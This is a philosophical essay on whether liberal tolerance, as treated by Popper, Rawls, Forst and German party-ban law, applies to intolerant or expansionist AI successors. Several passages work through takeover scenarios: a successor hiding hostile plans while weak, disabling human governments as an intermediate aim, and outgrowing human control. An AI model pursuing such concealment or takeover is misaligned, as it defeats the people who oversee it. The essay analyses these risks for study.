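# How far liberal tolerance extends to successors that are intolerant or expansionist

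## What tolerance means and what it is conditioned on

Liberal tolerance is the practice of leaving other people free to live by values one thinks mistaken. Its modern defence took shape during the religious conflicts of sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Europe. Liberals have usually offered tolerance on the conditions that those who receive it also extend it to others and do not harm them. The classic arguments concern people living under a common government. A newer question is how these conditions apply to a *successor*, meaning a mind or civilization, artificial or otherwise, that takes over from humanity as the main influence on the future.

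Suppose a civilization of machines has grown up alongside the human one. Its values leave no room for anyone else's, and if it had its way, every other project would eventually stop. It has injured nobody so far, and humans could still shut it down. It asks them to tolerate it, as liberals tolerate sects and hobbyists whose lives they find pointless. Whether humans should agree, and on what terms, depends on what the machines are asking for and on whether they only hold these values, plan to act on them or are already doing so.

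### Objection, power and restraint

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* defines tolerance as deliberately refraining from "negating" something that one judges negatively and has the power to negate, where negating can mean anything from condemnation to violent attack. Indifference to a neighbour's religion is therefore not tolerance, and neither is admiration for it. The Stoic forbearance of Epictetus, who grew up as a Roman slave, does not count either, because a slave has no power to do anything but bear with his master. The emperor Marcus Aurelius had the power to negate and so could practise tolerance, though he continued to persecute Christians.

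Whether holding back counts as tolerance also depends on the motive. Respect for other people's autonomy, modesty about one's own judgment, and a wish for reciprocity are tolerant reasons for holding back, but fear and the desire for profit are not.

Rainer Forst's *Toleration*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts the reasons for and against tolerating a practice into three components. *Objection* covers the reasons for thinking the practice wrong, *acceptance* the reasons for putting up with it anyway, and *rejection* the still stronger reasons for no longer putting up with it. As Forst explains in *Between Domination and Justice*, the acceptance reasons outweigh the objection without cancelling it. He also calls toleration a "normatively dependent concept", meaning that these reasons have to come from outside the concept, so it cannot settle by itself what humans would owe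 a successor.

Not every objection can be a basis for tolerance. Forst gives the example of a racist who restrains himself. If restraint were enough for tolerance, he would become more tolerant as his hatred grew, as long as he didn't act on it. He should give up the racist belief instead. The same reasoning would count against someone who objected to a successor only because it is not human. The neighbours of a successor that would end every other way of life have a better reason to object.

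The two encyclopedias differ slightly on power. Forst agrees that enduring what one cannot change is not toleration, but he denies that tolerant people must be able to suppress anyone. A weak minority can be tolerant, he argues, if it holds that it would not suppress others even if it could. It also seems to follow that a weak minority that would persecute others given the chance is already intolerant, even if its conduct is blameless. It is simplest to reserve the word *toleration* for choosing not to suppress something one objects to and could suppress, and to treat Forst's amendment as a point about dispositions, meaning what a party would do with power it lacks.

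### What neutrality promises

Toleration is a stance that one party takes towards another, while neutrality is a property of the institutions they share. A monarch who disliked a sect could tolerate it, but liberals expect a modern state to act more like a referee, taking no side and so having no dislike to restrain.

Alan Patten distinguishes two standards of neutrality in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). A state breaches *neutrality of justification* when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about the value of some conception of the good (a view of what makes a life worth living). It breaches *neutrality of effect* when its policy makes one such conception more or less successful than its rivals, relative to a suitable baseline, and the state does nothing to even out the difference.

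A playing field shows the gap. In Patten's example, a local authority that used to ban team sports on a piece of its land decides to let any group sign up for the sport of its choice. Plenty of residents want softball and only a handful want cricket. The softball players finally have somewhere to play, while the cricketers have a field and nowhere near enough people for a game. If the authority never asked which sport was better, its decision was neutral in justification, and it was plainly not neutral in effect. (Patten uses the case to argue for a standard of his own, neutrality of treatment, on which the state must accommodate rival views equally whatever comes of it.)

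Defenders of neutrality generally mention the effect standard only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, which also cites an argument that they do so too quickly. Patten drops it because almost no policy meets it. Even the basic liberties fail, since boring and unpopular ways of life do worse where people are free to leave them than where the law forces people to stay. But he thinks the justification standard allows too much. A government with no opinion on religious truth could establish the majority's church purely to strengthen its own authority, and its reasons would still be neutral.

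Unless qualified, *neutrality* here means neutrality of justification, which forbids anyone from defending the common rules by saying that one view of the good life is superior. A liberal who offers this neutrality to a successor does not promise that the successor's values, or human values, will do as well as any others.

Patten would also deny neutrality to some views altogether. He justifies neutrality as a way of giving everyone a fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning the chance to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. He therefore sees no reason for the state to be neutral towards conceptions hostile to other people having that chance. Someone who demanded neutral treatment for such a conception would be asking the state to respect his own opportunity by denying other people theirs.

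### Harm and reciprocity

Under the *harm condition*, tolerance ends where conduct injures others or violates their rights. Its best-known source is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which Mill argued that a community may rightfully use power over a member, against his will, only to prevent harm to others. Mill limited the interests that people must not injure to those that "ought to be considered as rights". A shopkeeper who loses her customers to a better shop is worse off, but few would say that she had a right to them. Anyone who applies the condition to a successor therefore needs a view about rights. Killing people violates their rights on any liberal view, but it is much less clear whether anybody has a right to matter and energy that no one has yet reached.

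Under the *reciprocity condition*, people owe tolerance only to those who extend it, or would extend it, to others. Forst finds the idea behind it in most of the classical texts on toleration, but he thinks the slogan "no toleration of the intolerant" is dangerous because those who call a group intolerant are so often one-sided and intolerant themselves. History gives some reason to worry about exclusions generally. In his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), one of the founding texts, John Locke denied toleration to Catholics, whom he considered loyal to a foreign authority, and to atheists, whom he thought nobody could trust.

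Some critics conclude that every limit on tolerance is an arbitrary act of intolerance. Forst replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that they confuse rejecting toleration as a norm with refusing to tolerate that rejection. His reply works only if there are grounds for distinguishing the two that others could accept. Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance and John Rawls's discussion of an intolerant sect are the best-known attempts to draw this distinction.

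An agent can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Members of a small religious order might farm, pay their taxes and harm nobody, yet teach that all other faiths should end, by force if need be. They would not return the tolerance they receive, because they would close every other temple in the country if they ever got the power. The owners of a mining company might be tolerant because they have never cared what anyone believes, prints or preaches, yet do serious harm because their company's waste is poisoning a town's wells.

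An intolerant successor might plan to abolish everything else but live peacefully until it acted. A liberal who relied on the harm condition alone would have to explain what entitled her to act against it before then. An expansionist successor might let every human being think and worship freely while it used up the land and sunlight they need to live. If she relied on reciprocity of opinion alone, she would have no grounds to object.

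*Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, touches on both conditions, harm and reciprocity, in a passage on people with odd values. Carlsmith writes that a liberal asks whether they are breaking laws or directly hurting anyone, along with some further, contested questions. If the answers are no, "let them be, and may they do the same towards 'us.'" Here the harm condition determines whom the liberal tolerates. Carlsmith presents reciprocity as a hope, and it is not obvious what follows if the others don't reciprocate.

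### Degrees of intolerance and kinds of response

To call an agent intolerant can mean any of the following:

- It believes that suppressing other values would be right, and does no more than believe it.
- It would suppress them if it were able to.
- It is suppressing them now.

Belief alone need not break either the reciprocity condition or the harm condition. A person can think that suppression would be right in principle and still keep a promise never to take part in it. Readiness to act on that belief breaks the reciprocity condition but not the harm condition, and acting on it now normally breaks both. Readiness is harder to detect than conduct, because a weak agent with plans of conquest has every reason to behave as a tolerant one would. Its good behaviour therefore proves little about what it would do later.

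Intolerant agents also differ in what they want from everyone else. An agent may want to be left alone, or it may want a share of power, with some say in the rules and in what happens to common resources. In other cases, the question may be whether to create such an agent at all, or whether to hand the future over to it.

Carlsmith moves from leaving others alone to sharing power with them, using a thought experiment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who could take over the world with an AI. They direct it to do what all present-day humans would want if their wishes were idealized, to the extent that those idealized humans would agree. Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone, not just the programmers, for reasons such as fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith asks why only humans should be included.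 If AIs with moral standing and their own values already share the world by then, he finds it plausible that the same reasons apply to some of them too. Excluding AIs because their influence would make the future worse by human lights would also exclude many humans.

Carlsmith does not mean to empower agents who want to murder everyone or keep slaves. Even so, giving an agent a say over the whole future grants it far more than non-interference does, and a person might accept the argument for non-interference but reject the argument for giving it a say. Creating an agent is a different matter again, because before the agent exists there is nobody to suppress or spare.

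Each case from here on has a place on both scales: how far the intolerance goes, and which response is in question.

### Expansion and superior power

Some successors would be dangerous neighbours without being intolerant in any ordinary sense. An agent has *expansionist ends* when more territory, matter or energy would always serve its aims. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only aim is to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips. It would threaten people because it could use the atoms they are made of, not because it objected to their religion. The order of farmers described above is the opposite case, since it is bitterly opposed to other faiths but might be content with one valley.

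Mill's argument was not designed for agents that have a use for everything within reach. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of its assumptions is that conduct that concerns only the agent can be distinguished from conduct that affects others. Much of what humans do concerns only themselves, but this is true of much less of what such an agent does, unless it stops at the boundary of what it may control without others' permission.

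Carlsmith distinguishes the fear that a paperclip maximizer will kill people and take what is theirs from the fear that its values will steer the future and leave it worthless. Killing and theft cross boundaries that liberal societies already defend, by force if necessary. He thinks it is far less clear how ordinary liberal norms would apply to the steering if one could be sure that the killing and theft would not happen. He assumes in this discussion that the AIs are sentient, though he is open to tolerating some that are not.

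The main difference between a successor and a religious minority is that the successor ends up stronger. Two of the conceptions of toleration that Forst describes show why this matters. Under the *permission conception*, an authority or majority lets a minority live by its beliefs as long as the minority accepts its inferior position, as in the Edict of Nantes of 1598. Under the *coexistence conception*, groups of roughly equal strength tolerate one another because peace serves them better than conflict; Forst's example is the Augsburg peace of 1555. Such a peace can fail when one group grows stronger, because that group may no longer see a reason to keep it.

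A successor might pass through both arrangements, first living by humans' permission and then reaching near parity with them for a time. After that, humans would live by the successor's permission and could no longer tolerate it in the strict sense, any more than the slave could tolerate his master.

A majority that misjudges a sect it tolerates still has its courts and police. If humans misjudged a successor, there might be nobody left who could correct the mistake. A secure majority can often leave open whether a sect is ready to suppress others, but for humans judging a successor, that question is urgent while they are still the stronger party. Forst's *respect conception* depends less on the balance of strength, because its parties regard one another as moral and political equals and look for common rules that all of them can accept. But a successor with no room for other values is unlikely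 to take part on those terms.

Unequal power also weakens one of the practical arguments for tolerance. Carlsmith observes that tolerance is often useful because it lets agents of broadly comparable strength cooperate when they might otherwise fight. He notes that Yudkowsky typically imagines a future in which either the AIs or the humans hold all the power, which would make a truce less useful. Carlsmith is reluctant to give up the practical argument, because he thinks humans and AIs may well have comparable power, at least in expectation, at crucial stages along the way. He is interested in arrangements made early enough to give AIs with different values a reason to work with humans on a settlement that both could regard as fair.

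## Popper's paradox of tolerance and the banning of anti-democratic parties

Karl Popper, an Austrian philosopher then teaching in New Zealand, made the best-known argument against tolerating the intolerant in part of an endnote to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945, chapter 7, note 4). Yascha Mounk writes in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* that Popper barely returned to the topic for the rest of his life.

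Popper starts his note with what he calls the paradox of freedom. If nobody restrains anyone, the bully is free to enslave the meek, so complete freedom from restraint leads to a great deal of restraint. He then argues similarly that unlimited tolerance "must lead to the disappearance of tolerance," because the intolerant will destroy a tolerant society that is not prepared to defend itself.

Popper immediately adds that he does not want society always to suppress intolerant philosophies. He thinks suppression would be most unwise as long as people can answer them with argument and public opinion can keep them in check. But he claims a right to suppress them if necessary, even by force, because their followers may be unwilling to argue at all. Their leaders may denounce all argument as deceptive, forbid followers to listen to it, and teach them to answer it with "their fists or pistols".

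The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Some people would suppress other ways of life if they could, and some of these people will not listen to argument.
2. A society with unlimited tolerance never uses force against them, even when they attack.
3. If they attack and nobody resists by force, they will destroy the tolerant, and tolerance will go too.
4. So a society with unlimited tolerance will lose its tolerance.
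5. People who value tolerance have reason to stop it from disappearing.
6. So they should claim the right to suppress the intolerant by force, and use it when argument and public opinion no longer hold the intolerant back.

None of these steps contradicts another. A society could tolerate everyone and last for centuries if nobody in it wanted to attack it, or if those who did were too few or too disorganized to succeed. Popper's "must" is a prediction about how people behave, and it could be false. The "paradox" is only that a policy of tolerating everything would defeat its own purpose.

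### What Popper would suppress

A popular version of the argument is much simpler. Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration* describes a cartoon, widely shared on social media, in which Popper explains his paradox. People who know this version often take it to mean that a tolerant society should silence intolerant opinions. James Kierstead and Michael Johnston, whose 2019 remarks appear in China Heritage's *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025), complained that many people had misunderstood the paradox and that it had even been used to try to stifle free speech. Mounk argues that Popper did not advocate censorship.

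In keeping with his note on the paradox of tolerance, Popper would leave alone an intolerant person, such as a racist who prints pamphlets and debates his critics, as long as other people could answer him, because he is still arguing.

The last lines of Popper's passage are harder to reconcile with Mounk's reading. Popper says that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance and persecution should be a crime, like incitement to murder or kidnapping. Incitement is speech, so Popper would punish some speech before any violence occurred.

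How much speech Popper would punish depends on what he meant by intolerance. A commenter on Chvykov's *Against the paradox of tolerance* suggests that he meant people who advocate violence against their opponents. On the commenter's account, American law lets the state punish specific, credible threats and the advocacy of imminent lawless action, and Popper would also punish some people who advocate violence that is not imminent. This reading makes the end of Popper's note consistent with its beginning, and it does not support silencing people for their opinions.

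### Whether a tolerant society could survive without suppression

Popper claimed that unlimited tolerance leads to the disappearance of tolerance, but a critic can deny that this is inevitable. Chvykov compares Popper's picture to a pencil balanced on its tip, which the slightest push will topple. But people have kept pencils balanced this way with quite small forces, and he asks whether tolerance itself could supply the force.

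If living among tolerant people tends to make others slightly more tolerant, even when nobody sets out to convert them, intolerance might die out without anyone suppressing it. Persecution might speed this up, since killing people who do not resist can win sympathy for their cause. Chvykov thinks the effect depends on dense social ties, and suggests that Gandhi's campaign might have failed if the press had not reported it in England.

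He admits that a psychopath with a machine gun could do a lot of damage in such a society, and that the murder of millions of Jews in the Second World War did not stop the persecution, which ended only when others used force. His commenters add that intolerance is contagious too, partly because people who feel threatened prepare to fight. One argues that people mostly copy behaviour that succeeds. Neo-Nazis recruit few followers where most people despise them, but under a Nazi government, being tolerant would ruin people's careers.

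Chvykov replies that the question is quantitative and depends on how contagious tolerance is and how common people immune to it are. That seems right, and it means the answer can differ between populations. His mechanism works only on minds that imitate their neighbours and respond to the sight of a martyr, and a successor might do neither. If it were also strong enough to win alone, it would not matter how tolerant everyone else had become.

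Recent work on long-term risk treats fanatical ideologies as a danger in their own right, which bears on Popper's assumption that some people will not listen to argument. The concern is people whose beliefs have hardened into closed systems, who see the world as a struggle between good and evil and hold that victory justifies any means. A fanatical regime can maintain and even improve its technology while moral reflection and open criticism decay, as happened in Nazi Germany, and better technology lets it do more harm. This work proposes familiar liberal safeguards, such as the separation of powers, the rule of law and universal rights.

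Critics of this work answer that liberal states have also supported atrocities. The United States supported the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. A defender attributes that support largely to fanatical anti-communism and considers it a failure to live up to liberal principles. Even if that is right, it should worry anyone who relies on Popper's argument, because those who backed the killings also believed they were defending freedom against an intolerant enemy.

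### Militant democracy

Popper did not say who should decide when the intolerant have stopped arguing and become dangerous, a question constitutional lawyers have had to answer. In 1937 Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had emigrated to the United States, used the term *militant democracy* for a democracy that restricts the political freedoms of those who would use them to abolish it. He saw fascism more as a technique for taking power than as a doctrine, and thought it succeeded because democracies extended every freedom to their enemies. He urged democracies to legislate against fascism while they still could.

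West Germany built the idea into its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Article 21 protects the freedom of political parties. Its second paragraph, however, makes a party unconstitutional if its aims or its adherents' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order" or to endanger the state's existence. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) and the judgment that follows them trace this rule to the last years of the Weimar Republic and the rise of the Nazis. The judges repeat "No absolute freedom for the enemies of freedom", a formula the court had used before.

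They also write that the drafters of the Basic Law no longer believed a state could be purely neutral between parties, and so placed a few principles outside party competition. Patten similarly refuses to extend neutrality to views that would deny others a fair opportunity.

The only protected principles are human dignity (including equality before the law), democracy and the rule of law. A party cannot be banned for campaigning for a constitutional monarchy or a centralized state, since free democracies can have either. It also cannot be banned for campaigning to replace parliament with referendums, unless it is clearing the way for a one-party state.

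### Hostile aims and the capacity to achieve them

The court has banned two parties, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party (SRP) in 1952 and the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) in 1956, according to Fakti.bg's *Alice Weidel expects a new attempt to ban the AfD in 2027*. In the KPD case the judges held that they could ban a party even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

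In 2017 the court abandoned that position in a case about the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) summarizes the ruling. The NPD wanted to replace the constitution with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community" and to strip most rights from everyone outside that community. The judges found clear parallels to National Socialism and found that the party was working systematically towards its aims, but they unanimously refused to ban it.

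The judges relied on the word "seeks". They held that a party does not seek to abolish the democratic order merely by believing it should be abolished. The party must act on its aims, and there must be "specific and weighty indications" that it could at least possibly succeed. The court calls this second requirement *potentiality* and assesses it by looking at the party's membership, money, organization, election results, allies and methods.

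The NPD did badly on nearly all of these measures. It had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament, and it had won 1.3 percent of the vote in the 2013 federal election. In more than fifty years it had never gained a lasting place in a state parliament, and the other parties in the federal and state parliaments would not form coalitions with it. Its attempts to dominate particular places had worked only in the tiny village of Jamel. The judges left it to the police and the criminal courts to deal with its members' threats and intimidation.

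The potentiality requirement is fairly easy to meet. The party need not have committed any crime or created a specific danger. The judges rejected waiting until the overthrow of democracy was probable, because the drafters, with Weimar in mind, had wanted the state to intervene early. If a party uses violence for its aims, that will normally be enough, and so may an "atmosphere of fear" in a single region. John Rawls set a similar condition for restricting an intolerant sect, that the tolerant have good reason to fear for their security.

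The European Court of Human Rights also held, in *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003), that a state may ban a party before it seizes power and starts dismantling democracy. However, the court referred to a danger that was "sufficiently established and imminent". At least one legal scholar considers this standard stricter than the German one, but the German judges deny that it is.

### Withholding support

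In 2017 the judges indicated that a constitutional amendment could introduce penalties short of a ban, according to Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2024), a briefing by a state parliament's research service. Parliament passed such an amendment that July. It added a new third paragraph to Article 21, which excludes a party from state funding if it is working to abolish the democratic order, whether or not the party could succeed.

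The court first used this power on 23 January 2024, against the same party, which had renamed itself Die Heimat ("the homeland"). The exclusion lasts six years, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024). The party had 3,199 members at the end of 2020 and won 0.1 percent of the vote in the 2021 federal election. That share was too small to qualify for state funding, so the party had already stopped receiving it before the ruling.

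The judges had to explain why denying a party public funding did not violate the equality of parties. They answered that the democratic principle guarantees equal opportunities only to parties that themselves respect basic democratic principles. This reciprocity condition governs access to public funding. To dissolve a party, the state must also show that the party has some chance of achieving its aims. German law therefore allows a weak party with hostile aims to exist but does not require the public to fund it.

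### A party too large to ignore

The court has not yet applied the 2017 standard to a party with wide support. The obvious candidate is the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party that won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. In May 2025, the domestic intelligence agency classified the AfD as a confirmed right-wing extremist organization. On 26 February 2026, an administrative court in Cologne largely granted the party's request for interim relief. The main hearing is due to start on 10 March 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026).

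Only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the federal government can apply for a ban on the AfD. Henzler and Steinke report in *Kommt Bewegung in die Debatte um ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren?* that all three are hesitating. In early December 2026 politicians were still arguing over whether to prepare an application, and the Constitutional Court had not ruled on the party's aims.

Much of the dispute is about timing. n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reports that at least 1,051 jurists signed an open letter accusing the AfD of violating human dignity and democracy and calling for immediate ban proceedings, before it was too late. A month later, Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the attempt politically very unwise and said that a ban had no chance (n-tv, *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte*,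 2026). Alexander Dobrindt, the federal interior minister, wants to defeat the party by governing well. Georg Maier, Thuringia's interior minister, told Deutschlandfunk that he could not be certain of success but that the constitution obliged the state to try (*Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten*, 2026).

The judges said the NPD was too marginal to matter, which nobody could say of the AfD. The open questions are what the AfD's aims are and whether a ban would do more harm than good. Whatever the answers, there might be little time between when a party that wants to end democracy becomes strong enough to ban lawfully and when it becomes too popular to ban safely.

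### Applying the test to a successor

Germany can ban a party only if the party is acting on hostile aims and has the capacity to achieve them. A small party usually meets the capacity requirement last. The NPD pursued its aims for half a century while the state monitored its membership and votes.

A successor could reverse this order. It might be able to displace humans long before anyone knew whether it wanted to, and before it had done anything hostile. Capacity would then no longer distinguish dangerous agents from harmless ones, because all of them would have it, and we would have to tell them apart by the evidence about their aims.

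That evidence would probably be worse than the evidence about a party. German judges work out a party's real aims, which may differ from its professed ones, from its programmes, leaders' speeches, training materials and newspapers. A party produces this evidence because it has to recruit members and win votes, which is hard to do in secret. A successor that didn't need votes could keep its plans secret.

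If a successor's plans are known, the German court's definition of a hostile aim can cover it even if it does not hate democracy, because the court counts intermediate aims as well as final ones. A paperclip maximizer has no objection to democracy in itself, but if it planned to disable human governments because they might interfere with its factories, abolishing democracy would be one of its intermediate aims. The definition would be harder to apply to a successor that meant only to outgrow everyone else by lawful means.

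Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. When the court dissolves a party, the police can close its offices and the state can confiscate its money. The state could not enforce a ruling against an agent stronger than itself, especially one that had already spread beyond the Earth. Suppression could therefore work only until the agent grew too strong, which may happen before there is enough evidence of hostile aims to persuade a careful judge.

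Anyone who applied the 2017 standard faithfully might miss that moment. To avoid that, humans would have to do the opposite of the KPD ruling and suppress an agent for its capacity alone, without knowing its aims. Popper's argument does not support this, because he would suppress only people who have given up argument for force, and being powerful is not evidence that someone has done so.

The funding rule suggests a less drastic response. Humans would not have to destroy a machine civilization in order to refuse it control of power stations, weapons or public offices. Withholding such things wrongs it far less than suppression would, so it seems reasonable to do so on weaker evidence, and it could postpone the moment after which suppression is impossible. It would have to happen early, though. The ruling against Die Heimat came after the party had already lost its funding, and a refusal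 to empower a successor that no longer needed human help would have as little effect. (Popper's argument is about intolerant people who already exist, so it does not settle whether to create such an agent.)

### The danger of abuse

Forst's worry about one-sided accusers also applies to party bans, because a party's accusers are often its rivals. Requiring that a party have the capacity to achieve its aims before it can be banned may make this worse, since the rule exempts hopeless parties and exposes those that might win. A government that wanted to remove its opponents could call every successful one an enemy of freedom.

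The European Court of Human Rights has found several of Turkey's party bans unjustified. In two cases, decided in 2002 and 2016, individual members had endorsed violence on a few occasions, and the court held that banning the whole party was disproportionate.

A state's informants can also make the evidence against a party unreliable. The first attempt to ban the NPD began in 2001 and failed on procedural grounds. *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* (Theil 2017) attributes this chiefly to intelligence informants holding senior positions in the party. Speeches that paid state informants helped to write are poor evidence of what a party wants.

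The best reply is to accept the danger and try to contain it through procedure. In Germany, a court decides whether to ban a party, but only other bodies can bring the case. Until the court rules, no authority may act against the party's existence, however hostile the party is. In 2017 the court also required the state to withdraw its informants from the party's leadership before the proceedings. It barred the state from relying substantially on material that informants had helped to write, and from spying on the party's legal strategy.

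The state then lost its case against a party whose aims the judges had likened to those of the Nazis. There have been only two bans since 1949, the last in 1956. On this record, a ban is not an easy way for a government to remove its opponents. Giving up the power to ban parties would also carry a risk, because an intolerant party that won office could suppress others without any such safeguards.

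This reply is fairly convincing for a country with independent courts, but much less so for humans judging a successor. They would be both accuser and judge, and they would gain from a guilty verdict. A mistake might destroy an innocent civilization.

The successor could also apply the test to humans. Some humans would want to shut it down, and for a while humans could, so humanity might appear to it to have both hostile aims and the capacity to achieve them. If both sides reasoned this way, each would have grounds to strike before the other became too strong. To avoid that, they would need a judge that both trusted, or at least some way of checking each other's aims while neither was yet strong enough to ignore the result safely.

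## Rawls's intolerant sect

In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) asked what a tolerant society owes its enemies, whereas Popper had asked how it could survive them. The discussion takes up about four pages in section 35 of the book, which was first published in 1971. Rawls had in mind political parties that would suppress constitutional liberties whenever they got the power, and university teachers who reject intellectual freedom. His worked example is an intolerant religious sect, and he thinks the argument extends to the other cases with suitable changes.

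His answers rely on the *original position*, a thought experiment in which people choose the basic rules of their society without knowing their own religion or moral views, or whether most of their neighbours share them. Rawls argues that they would insist on equal liberty of conscience. They could instead let the dominant religion persecute the rest and gamble on belonging to the majority, but he thinks anyone who did so would not be taking her own convictions seriously. Rawls calls a society *well-ordered* when its members accept the principles chosen in this way and its institutions follow them.

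### Whether the sect may complain

Rawls first argues that an intolerant sect has no right to complain when others refuse to tolerate it. A complaint appeals to a principle that both sides accept, so people can complain only about violations of principles they themselves acknowledge. If a sect would close every other temple, its members cannot protest in good faith when someone closes theirs.

A sincere member might answer that he is not asking for special treatment, since he believes that everyone, himself included, should obey God and accept the truth, and that the others are mistaken about what the truth is. Rawls is willing to grant that everyone should obey God, but he denies that this entitles any person or institution to decide for other people what obeying God involves. In the original position, each person would insist on deciding that for herself. Even a believer who treats her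 church as infallible exercises this liberty when she chooses to accept its authority, and she remains free to leave.

Rawls's case depends more on this second argument than on the first. The point about good faith applies only to people who want an exception for themselves, and a consistent fanatic doesn't want one. To answer him, Rawls needs the original position, which the fanatic may well reject.

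Some successors would be easier to answer. If a successor held that any territory belongs to whoever can make the most use of it, it could not object if a more efficient rival took its own territory on the same grounds.

### When others may restrict it

According to Rawls, the fact that the sect cannot complain does not entitle others to suppress it. Anyone may object when a principle of justice is violated, whether or not they do so on the sect's behalf. For example, burgling a burglar's house is still a crime, and his neighbours can protest even though he is in no position to. Citizens of a just society also have a duty to uphold its constitution, and others' disposition to act unjustly does not by itself release them from that duty.

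A serious threat can release the tolerant from their duty to tolerate. Everyone in the original position would agree to a right of self-preservation, so justice does not require people to stand by while others destroy the basis of their existence. The hard case is a sect that poses no immediate danger to anyone's liberty. Rawls holds that the tolerant may restrict its freedom only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and that of the institutions of liberty are in danger. They may not use the danger as a pretext or act out of panic. Even when this condition is not met, the state can force members of the sect to respect other people's liberty, for instance by punishing them if they burn down a temple.

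In the preceding section of the book, Rawls explains what reasons could justify limiting liberty of conscience. The evidence must be acceptable to everyone, so it is limited to ordinary observation and uncontroversial science. The harm to public order must be "reasonably certain or imminent", and in some cases even a probable harm is not enough. Rousseau, for example, would not have tolerated religions that teach there is no salvation outside the church, because he thought people could not live in peace with neighbours they believed to be damned. Rawls replies that experience has not borne this out, and that even a plausible psychological argument cannot replace evidence from experience.

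The two sections are not fully consistent, since "reasonably certain or imminent" sounds stricter than the "considerable risks" Rawls mentions in section 35. Perhaps he means that people must have firm evidence of the danger, even if they cannot be sure of the outcome. On that reading, his threshold is close to the one the German court adopted in 2017.

The demand for common experience is hard to meet in the case of a successor, because nobody has lived through the replacement of humanity, and anyone who did would learn from it too late to act. Until then, much of the case for fearing a successor would rest on arguments about how agents with certain goals are likely to behave. These arguments might be better than Rousseau's, but they are of the same type, and a strict follower of Rawls would have to discount them. Tests of how such agents behave could count for more, provided that both sides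 of the dispute accepted the results.

### What the restriction is for

Rawls also holds that the tolerant may use this right only to preserve equal liberty under a just constitution. They may not restrict some people's liberty just to produce more liberty overall. A government could not, for example, silence a harmless sect because everybody else would then feel a little freer. Only the intolerant may lose any liberty, and only to protect a constitution whose principles they too would accept in the original position.

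Rawls's reasoning would therefore not allow humans to suppress a successor just because its civilization would be dull, or because they expected a better future without it. Carlsmith distinguishes the fear of being killed from the fear of a worthless future. The fear of being killed can meet Rawls's threshold, since killing people ends their liberty, but the fear of a worthless future is a judgment about which way of life is better.

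### How free institutions win people over

Rawls thinks that tolerating an intolerant sect is usually less risky than it looks, because just institutions are stable. When injustice begins to spread, forces arise that tend to correct it. One of these forces is psychological. Other things equal, people become loyal over time to a just constitution that protects their liberties and benefits them. A sect that enjoys equal liberty will therefore tend to lose its intolerance. Suppressing the sect would deny its members the equal liberty that might have changed their minds.

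Rawls allows two exceptions. The sect may be so strong at the start that it can impose its will immediately, or it may grow so fast that the psychological process has no time to work. Citizens then face what he calls "a practical dilemma which philosophy alone cannot resolve." Whether they should limit the sect's liberty depends on the circumstances. The theory of justice only describes the constitution they should try to preserve.

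How fast a sect grows matters because its members need time to grow attached to the constitution. A sect that starts with 1 percent of the population and doubles its share every generation reaches 64 percent after six generations, or about 150 years, which leaves plenty of time. If its share doubles every year, it reaches 64 percent in six years.

More generally, suppose the sect's intolerant members multiply by *g* over some period, and that just institutions then win over a fraction *c* of them. The number of intolerant members shrinks only if *g*(1 − *c*) is less than 1. When the sect doubles, *g* is 2, and the institutions have to win over more than half its members before it doubles again. (Rawls gives no formula, and real conversion would be messier than this.)

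The dilemma is hard because waiting is the best way to find out how quickly the members are changing. Citizens who act early may wrong people who were about to become good neighbours, but citizens who wait until they are sure may no longer be able to act.

### A successor in place of the sect

Rawls's optimism depends on the sect being fairly weak and slow to grow, and on its members responding to fair treatment. A human sect will often meet all of these conditions, but a successor might meet none of them.

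Each member of a sect has one vote and roughly ordinary abilities, so a sect can seldom become powerful without becoming large. A single successor, however, might be powerful on its own. Rawls's advice, like a ban on a political party, is useful only while the successor is still the weaker side.

A sect grows through births and conversions. Children take years to grow up, and converts have usually spent years living under the institutions they are now supposed to reject. A successor that could copy itself would not have to wait for either. But artificial minds might also learn from experience much faster than humans do. In the formula above, a large *g* is harmless if *c* is large enough, so the worrying case is a successor that multiplies quickly but changes its mind slowly.

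The most doubtful of the three is whether the successor would change its mind at all. Rawls's psychological principle is a generalization about human beings. A paperclip maximizer living under a just constitution would benefit a great deal, because the courts would protect its factories from thieves and frightened humans. But it would have no reason to feel loyalty in return, and once it could protect its own factories, it would have no further use for the courts. Another successor might have something closer to human feelings about fairness and respond much as the sect does. Nobody could tell which kind they were dealing with just by observing that it had benefited from the law.

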